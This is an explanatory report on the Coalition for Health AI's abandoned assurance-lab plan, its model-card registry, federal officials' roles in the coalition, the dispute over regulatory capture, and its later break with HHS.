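Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, insisted in October 2024 that an AI tool be validated "in the situation in which it's being used", as Axios reported in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). CHAI did not dispute this. It had asked in the Blueprint for validation at the site, or at least under local conditions, and its *Building Trust in Health AI* describes testing labs as a complement to local validation. One idea for making lab tests better reflect local conditions was to give each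 lab data from its own part of the country.

### Independence and payment

Anderson told Axios he wanted labs that "don't have commercial entanglements with the vendor" whose model they were testing. But the likely hosts developed algorithms themselves. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* names Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford as sites for labs, and all three develop many. A lab at Duke might have no stake in a vendor's product but still belong to an institution with a competing one. Vendors also worried about exposing their intellectual property to a competitor.

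About 80 people from member organisations discussed these problems at a CHAI meeting in Las Vegas in October 2024, which Fierce Healthcare covered in *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. A CHAI employee pointed to manufacturing, where some labs both make and test products but must disclose their interests in detail. Buyers could then give less weight to results from a lab with a conflict of interest, but disclosure would not remove the conflict.

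Participants disagreed more about who should pay. They agreed that developers would pay for a test before submitting a product to the FDA. But many algorithms never go to the FDA, and a large medical centre might see no reason to send a lab a model it had built for its own patients. When a hospital wanted to test a product before buying it, some thought the hospital should pay, since it already bore the cost of trials. A vendor that paid might expect approval in return, and would probably add the cost to its price anyway. One doctor suggested splitting the cost.

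There was some evidence of demand. Anderson had said on the podcast that hospitals' lawyers were worried about liability for discriminatory algorithms under a new federal rule and were making the hospitals ask vendors for independent validation. But these requests did not show that hospitals would pay for the testing, and CHAI was still debating who the customer would be while promising to announce its first two labs by the end of the year.

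### The quiet end of the labs

No testing labs were in place by the end of 2024. CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025 without announcing it at the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. In late May it certified its first "assurance resource provider", a partnership between the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools supplied patient data, and BeeKeeperAI's platform let developers test heart failure models on it without seeing the data or revealing their code.

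This was close to an assurance lab, and several of the objections proved right in its first weeks. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that the partnership could not validate a tool on a buyer's own patients. No models were in testing or waiting for it. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said that some companies' products were less ready than they claimed, while others had begun selling and feared that another validation "could create waves". Developers would pay according to the data and computing they needed. Mount Sinai, which supplied some of the test data, was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI and so stood to gain from the testing business.

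CHAI's terms had become more favourable to developers as well. It had earlier promised that the labs' results would be public, but the criteria in its *Assurance Resource Providers* made publication optional and required a performance report to meet "defined parameters approved by the model developer". A hospital could reasonably trust such a report less than the one CHAI had first described.

In June 2025 CHAI named four more providers: Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. They sold systems for managing AI inside a hospital, which is a different service from an outside test. That month Anderson told members at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead", and he told reporters the change was one of "naming conventions". By February 2026 CHAI was telling providers to stop calling themselves certified, and it merged the scheme into a broader partner programme.

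Anderson has since called the labs a misstep. He said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about testing before purchase, but "it was the post-deployment monitoring" that mattered to them. By his account, CHAI tested a hypothesis, listened to its members and adjusted. Mara Lederman, a co-founder of Signal1, also defended CHAI, comparing it to a startup that might change its language every three months.

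BeeKeeperAI's empty pipeline and the cost of oversight at large hospitals both fit this explanation. But CHAI never opened the network, so it did not find out whether hospitals would have used free, public, independent reports. Politics may also have contributed, since the plan collapsed soon after a change of administration. Federal health officials' public attack on CHAI cannot have caused the collapse, because it came months later, in October 2025.

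Critics objected as much to how CHAI handled the change as to the change itself. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that CHAI had gathered a large and motivated coalition and "thus far failed to deliver". An executive with direct knowledge of its work said it had rushed to define products before members agreed on a goal. Anderson said that many of the 32 organisations once interested in running labs had become resource providers. But Complira and ALIGNMT said they had joined CHAI only in spring 2025, and Signal1 said its formal relationship began in February 2025. It is unclear whether CHAI told all 32 organisations that the plan was over.

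Others have pursued the idea on a smaller scale. UMass Chan Medical School and MITRE opened a lab in March 2024, and the school's *AI Assurance Lab Overview* still advertises testing and monitoring. The American Heart Association is developing a lab for cardiovascular tools with the company Dandelion Health. *Misaligned by design*, a 2026 paper on AI in primary care, proposes giving similar work in the Nordic countries to medicines agencies and other bodies that already have a public mandate. That would address the concern about rival developers better than CHAI's plan did.

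### From tested tools to listed tools

The idea of a registry lasted longer than the proposal for labs. In the Blueprint, CHAI had suggested that individual institutions could keep registries within a uniform national framework, with labs helping to make the information trustworthy. Pencina took up the local part of this idea. In a JAMA article in late 2024, he argued for a federated registration system for AI tools deployed in health systems, in which separate registries share information without merging into one. He discussed the proposal on a podcast from JAMA Medical News (2024). Earlier that year, he had hoped for a CHAI registry that would also draw on local ones.

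Pencina's version starts from the tools hospitals use, as Duke's internal registration rule does. It could therefore be useful even without labs, by showing where a tool is running and how well it has worked there. But it would depend on hospitals reporting their failures as well as their successes.

CHAI launched a simpler registry on 28 February 2025 with Avanade, a joint venture of Microsoft and Accenture. Developers fill in model cards for their products, and hospitals can compare them. Healthcare Dive reported that listing and access were free and open to non-members, though CHAI might later charge for some features. A listing means that the vendor has completed the card correctly, as Fierce Healthcare noted in *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*, but not that anyone has validated the model.

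The registry was still running in 2026. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page offers draft versions of the card and a completed example for Aidoc software that flags suspected bleeding in the skull. In August, CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) promoted the registry to hospital committees with long queues of tools to review. The registry may well save them time in collecting basic facts, but the seller supplies those facts, and the registry is not the record of other hospitals' experience that Pencina wanted.

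### Missing evidence and state test programmes

In December 2026 Anderson argued in an interview with Hughes (2026), *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work, rather than policy. The labs were supposed to supply that proof. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports him on the shortage of evidence. It reports that nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios instead of real patient data.

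The interview concerned state sandboxes, which differ from the test environments in the Blueprint. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* explains that these are legal programmes in which regulators let a developer try out a system for a limited time, under supervision, in ways the law might otherwise prohibit. A sandbox can produce evidence from real care, unlike a lab working with stored records. But each state may set different conditions, and Anderson warned in November that companies facing 50 sets of rules might decide that small states were not worth the trouble.

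Utah already has such a trial, in which a system from the company Doctronic helps renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending it, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. According to Tanner, the trial was still in its first phase in November, with a clinician authorising every request. At that stage the trial can measure how often clinicians agree with the system, but not how patients would fare if the system acted alone.

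## Federal observers, industry members and the charge of regulatory capture

Utah sets the terms on which a company may test its product. CHAI wanted private organisations to do most of the testing, with encouragement from federal officials. Startups, investors and Republican members of Congress called that plan regulatory capture, meaning control of rules by the firms or institutions they should restrain. In October 2025, two senior federal health officials wrote that the previous administration had given CHAI the power to regulate.

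### Who took part in the Blueprint

In the Blueprint's acknowledgements, CHAI thanked observers from six federal bodies:

- the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality
- the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the main public insurance programmes
- the FDA
- the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (the national health IT office)
- the National Institutes of Health
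- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

CHAI also thanked the companies Google, Microsoft, Optum and SAS. The other organisations were universities, health systems and MITRE. The list includes no patient group or startup, although CHAI wrote in the same document that patient advisory groups and software vendors should have a say.

The list of founding members in CHAI's press release is slightly different. It also includes Google, Microsoft and SAS, but it has Change Healthcare, which handles payments and records for hospitals and insurers, in place of Optum. Optum completed its merger with Change on 3 October 2022, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Optum and Change Healthcare Complete Combination* (2022), six months before the Blueprint appeared. Becker's Hospital Review's *Optum, Change Healthcare complete $7.8B merger* names UnitedHealth as Optum's parent company, so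 both companies belonged to the same group by then. The group had a direct interest in any standard on bias, since Optum made the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness. Pencina joined the group in 2025.

CHAI grew from about 150 organisations at the Blueprint's release to about 3,000 by October 2025. It had not yet introduced dues when it opened general membership in March 2024, so signing up was easy. Its membership counts were also imprecise. Anderson gave Politico's Ruth Reader a figure of 1,800 for an article of 11 March, but three days later CHAI (2024) announced "more than 1500".

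A later figure of 5,000 "members" may not be comparable, because Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, did not say whether all of them were organisations. The figure comes from slides for a Minnesota state working group. The slides are dated January 2025 but mention events from later that year, so they probably date from January 2026.

### Observer, board member, co-author, regulator

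Federal officials dealt with CHAI in several capacities, which both CHAI and its critics sometimes confused.

| Role | Who held it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Six federal bodies, by the time of the Blueprint | Following CHAI's discussions without being members |
| Nonvoting board member | Troy Tazbaz and Micky Tripathi, March to July 2024 | Sitting on the board without a vote |
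| Co-author | Tazbaz and Tripathi, in the JAMA article of December 2023 | Publicly supporting a network of labs, without creating any legal duty |
| Regulator | The FDA and the national health IT office, within their legal powers | Making and enforcing binding rules |

Tazbaz was director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, and Tripathi was the national coordinator for health IT, according to CHAI's announcement of its board. Fierce Healthcare later described Tazbaz as head of the FDA's whole centre for medical devices, but that was Jeff Shuren's job, as his joint testimony to a House subcommittee shows (Cavazzoni, Marks and Shuren, 2024, *Check Up*).

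CHAI's wording made the roles harder to tell apart. In undated slides published by a national association of state legislatures, CHAI listed ten federal bodies as "US Govt Partners", a term that suggests a closer relationship than observing. When Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board, Anderson wrote that they had stepped down "as federal observers", although CHAI had appointed them as nonvoting members.

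The FDA's support also went beyond attendance. Its commissioner, Robert Califf, spoke at CHAI's launch as a nonprofit in March 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare, he said that AI oversight was "too large to be contained within the FDA" and that the agency would look to CHAI for an approach to regulating generative AI. Shuren was more reserved before Congress two months later, saying that the FDA might consider anything useful CHAI produced, "but they don't work for us, we don't work for them."

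Both officials left the board in early July 2024. Tripathi said that his new duties as the health department's chief AI officer could create conflicts of interest, and that his departure did not reflect on CHAI. The FDA said it no longer needed to take part at board level. Neither mentioned the critical letter that Republican lawmakers had sent the FDA on 18 June. Given the timing, the letter probably had some influence, but Tripathi's explanation is also plausible. HealthLeaders reported later in July that a reorganisation had widened his responsibilities across the department.

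### The capture argument and who made it

The charge of regulatory capture rests on the fact that CHAI's members build or sell AI and also write the guidance for judging it. If a federal agency or a hospital accreditor expects hospitals to follow that guidance, it becomes compulsory in practice, even if CHAI calls it voluntary. Large organisations can afford to comply and small ones may not, so the argument is that the guidance protects the members who wrote it from competition.

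Startups and their investors were making this case within days of CHAI's relaunch. Reader (2024) quoted Punit Soni, the founder of Suki AI, which makes software to reduce doctors' paperwork. He warned that working only with technology giants raised the risk of capture. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was more concerned about the universities. She said several organisations that were to review AI products ran their own AI incubators, so they could end up judging their competitors.

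Republicans took up the argument that spring. At the May House hearing where Shuren testified, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". *Lawmakers blast FDA for relationship to AI advocacy group* (Aguilar, 2024) reports that the June letter to the FDA alleged a "clear conflict of interest". The signatories supported the agency's aims but objected to handing its responsibilities to a body that, in their view, did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance.

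Miller-Meeks and three colleagues wrote to Tripathi later that year, Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They objected to labs that would charge fees and be made up of competing companies, and asked eleven questions about the health department's plans and legal authority.

The most severe version of the charge came from Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Marty Makary, who had succeeded Califf at the FDA. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, they compared CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. They accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing" and said HHS would not let CHAI or any other private group act as a regulator with implicit government backing.

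### Whose interests the members bring

CHAI's members clearly have commercial interests. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell AI and the computing it runs on. Halamka said in March 2024 that Mayo Clinic already had an assurance lab, which tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own. This is the conflict Yoo described, though Mayo could reasonably reply that a hospital has to test any algorithm it uses.

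The critics also have interests at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in health startups. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that the firm's founders endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 and have backed a $100 million effort to influence AI policy. These interests are a reason to check Yoo's claims, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

Some critics wanted lighter oversight, but Shamim Nemati, a professor at the University of California San Diego, told Reader that he would rather see AI go through government-regulated clinical trials at several sites. He worried that CHAI's labs might not test AI rigorously enough.

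### Who controls the guidance

Pencina responded to the June 2024 letter by telling Fierce Healthcare that it was a misconception that CHAI was closer to large technology companies than to small developers. He said large technology companies held only one of the board's seven votes. He later added that a third of CHAI's members were academic, a third commercial, and a third nonprofit health systems and advocacy groups, with "hundreds of startup members".

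He was right about the votes, since Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the only voting director from a large technology company. Morgan Cheatham, who chaired the startup advisory board, also had a vote, so the lawmakers were wrong if they meant small firms had no place at all. But Cheatham worked for a venture capital firm, Bessemer Venture Partners, and did not run a startup.

Pencina's answer also did not address the part of the complaint about health systems. Four of the seven voting directors, including Pencina, came from Mayo, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. These institutions were among the founding health systems that pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to an agreement Fierce Healthcare obtained. Yoo objected mainly to institutions like these, so the objection would have applied even if Microsoft had no vote.

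Large companies also had influence below the board. A Google executive and Horvitz led the industry advisory board, and another Google executive co-chaired the advisory board for patients and communities. According to Gizmodo, founding partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors.

Anderson defended the coalition by saying that each company had only one seat in a working group and that startups outnumbered the technology giants. In October 2025 he counted 700 startups among the 3,000 members. The one-seat rule limits a large company's voting power, but it does less to offset the advantage of having staff who can spend their working hours on a draft. A startup with ten employees may not be able to send anyone.

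Either the balance Pencina described has not lasted or CHAI now counts its members differently. According to Orr-Ewing's slides, 75% of members define themselves as "industry", and 24% of those are startups. That would make startups about 18% of all members and other businesses about 57%. "Industry" may include insurers and consultancies as well as technology firms, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a membership divided into equal thirds.

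### Whether the guidance could become compulsory

O'Neill and Makary wrote that HHS under Biden "gave CHAI and its Big Tech backers the power to regulate", but they cited no law, rule or contract granting that power. O'Neill contradicted the claim in an interview with Politico, stressing that CHAI had no regulatory authority, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. He later said he had wanted to correct "the perception" that CHAI was a regulator. Anderson also told members that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role."

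The op-ed had better evidence for its claims about what the Biden administration might have done next. In September 2024 Andrea Palm, then deputy secretary of HHS, announced that the administration would launch a national network of assurance labs. Anderson said at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant. Days before Trump took office, HHS published a strategic plan that cited the JAMA article. The department wrote that it "may consider whether there are areas where rulemaking may be appropriate", for example to encourage public-private validation of AI. Tripathi had co-written the article and was by then the department's chief AI officer, so the lawmakers had reason to ask about his role. But the plan did not commit HHS to making a rule, and the new administration had no obligation to pursue it.

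CHAI's stated ambitions gave the critics some support. The Blueprint had called for a coalition that could agree on a "canonical structure" for health AI standards, because CHAI feared that competing approaches would leave developers and hospitals unsure which to follow. Orr-Ewing's slides, shown after the op-ed, still advertised software "that align[s] to THE standard for health system AI governance". A group can hold such an ambition without legal power, and most technical standards begin this way. But calling the guidance voluntary answers the critics less fully than CHAI suggested, because vendors would find it difficult to ignore a standard that every large hospital adopted.

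Accreditation is the most likely way for that to happen without a new law. Most US hospitals qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, through a private accreditor. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, announced a partnership with CHAI on 11 June 2025, according to the American Hospital Association's news service (AHA). Their first joint guidance followed in September and was eight pages long, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CHAI and Joint Commission and HHS* (2025).

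The partnership could make CHAI's guidance compulsory in practice, because hospitals would have little choice about following it if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation. The September document does not do this. HIT Consultant described its recommendations as high-level and reported that hospitals could interpret those on policies, local validation and monitoring flexibly and fit them into existing processes. The recommendations are also addressed to hospitals, so they would affect developers only through what their customers asked for. The partners called the document the first of several, and later ones could be stricter.

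Federal regulators have also influenced CHAI. The national health IT office had already issued rules on what makers of certified records software must disclose about their AI, and Fox reported that CHAI had drawn up its transparency standards, set out as a form, to match them.

### Who would bear the cost

The claim that small firms would suffer most was never put to the test, because the labs never opened. CHAI had planned to charge dues on a sliding scale, and Anderson argued that testing a model on stored patient records would cost developers less than clinical trials at several sites. Neither side could show what a test would cost a company with one product. A fixed fee would certainly be a greater burden for that company than for Google, which is a good reason to subsidise testing but a weaker reason to oppose it altogether.

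A shared standard can also help small firms. Anderson said startups joined to learn what hospitals wanted, so they could sell one product to many of them. Without a common form, a startup may have to answer a different questionnaire from every hospital, and a cautious buyer may choose a company it already knows. On CHAI's model card, developers describe their training data in general terms rather than share the data itself, which reduces the risk of revealing secrets to a competitor.

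O'Neill told Politico that startups felt they had to join CHAI to compete, and that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work "for the analysis of their competitors". He said he had heard this from people in the industry, but the published accounts do not name a startup that CHAI kept out of the market. CHAI was also not the only choice. Microsoft had helped set up a separate network with health systems in spring 2024, and by late 2025 the accreditor URAC and the Consumer Technology Association were offering their own AI certification programmes.

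Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, according to Fierce Healthcare. The terms are not public. If CHAI earns more when those companies sell more, it has a reason to favour them over other small firms. The critics, whose argument was about technology giants, did not anticipate this arrangement.

### The break with HHS and what followed

The administration's hostility surprised Anderson. CHAI had met with Trump's transition team days after the November 2024 election and then with several HHS agencies. Anderson said these meetings were always at the government's request. He also attended the White House launch of the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025. CHAI had also hired a former aide to Republican Senator Mike Crapo as a lobbyist.

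Politico reported on 1 October 2025 that HHS did not support CHAI's effort to vet AI tools, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). A week later Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised an op-ed on X and wrote that "we must not let" CHAI "build a regulatory cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, but neither Kennedy nor the op-ed described such an agreement.

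CHAI then lost two of its four industry founding partners. STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reported on 10 October that Amazon had not renewed its membership and that Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company linked its decision to the administration. By February 2026, Microsoft had left and Horvitz had stepped down from the board. Fierce Healthcare attributed both companies' departures to the op-ed. That is plausible for Microsoft, but Amazon may have decided before the op-ed appeared, because its decision became public so soon afterwards.

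Anderson said in February that CHAI had lost no healthcare providers and had gained several, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI thought the dispute had made it pay more attention to its members, but doubted it would regain the trust of those who had left. The departures also changed the argument about regulatory capture, because two of the technology giants that critics had named were gone while the large hospitals remained.

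Pencina, who had defended CHAI in 2024, does not appear to have answered the op-ed publicly. Gizmodo, Becker's and Fierce Healthcare all quote Anderson on the op-ed. Orr-Ewing's slides list Pencina's new employer, UnitedHealth Group, as a CHAI member.

O'Neill's departure from HHS became public in February 2026. By then, Anderson was praising other HHS leaders and supporting much of the administration's AI policy, including better access to varied patient data. Orr-Ewing told the Minnesota group that CHAI still worked with federal and state agencies, including the FDA and the national health IT office, though her slides do not describe what the agencies did. In July 2026, CHAI also launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026).
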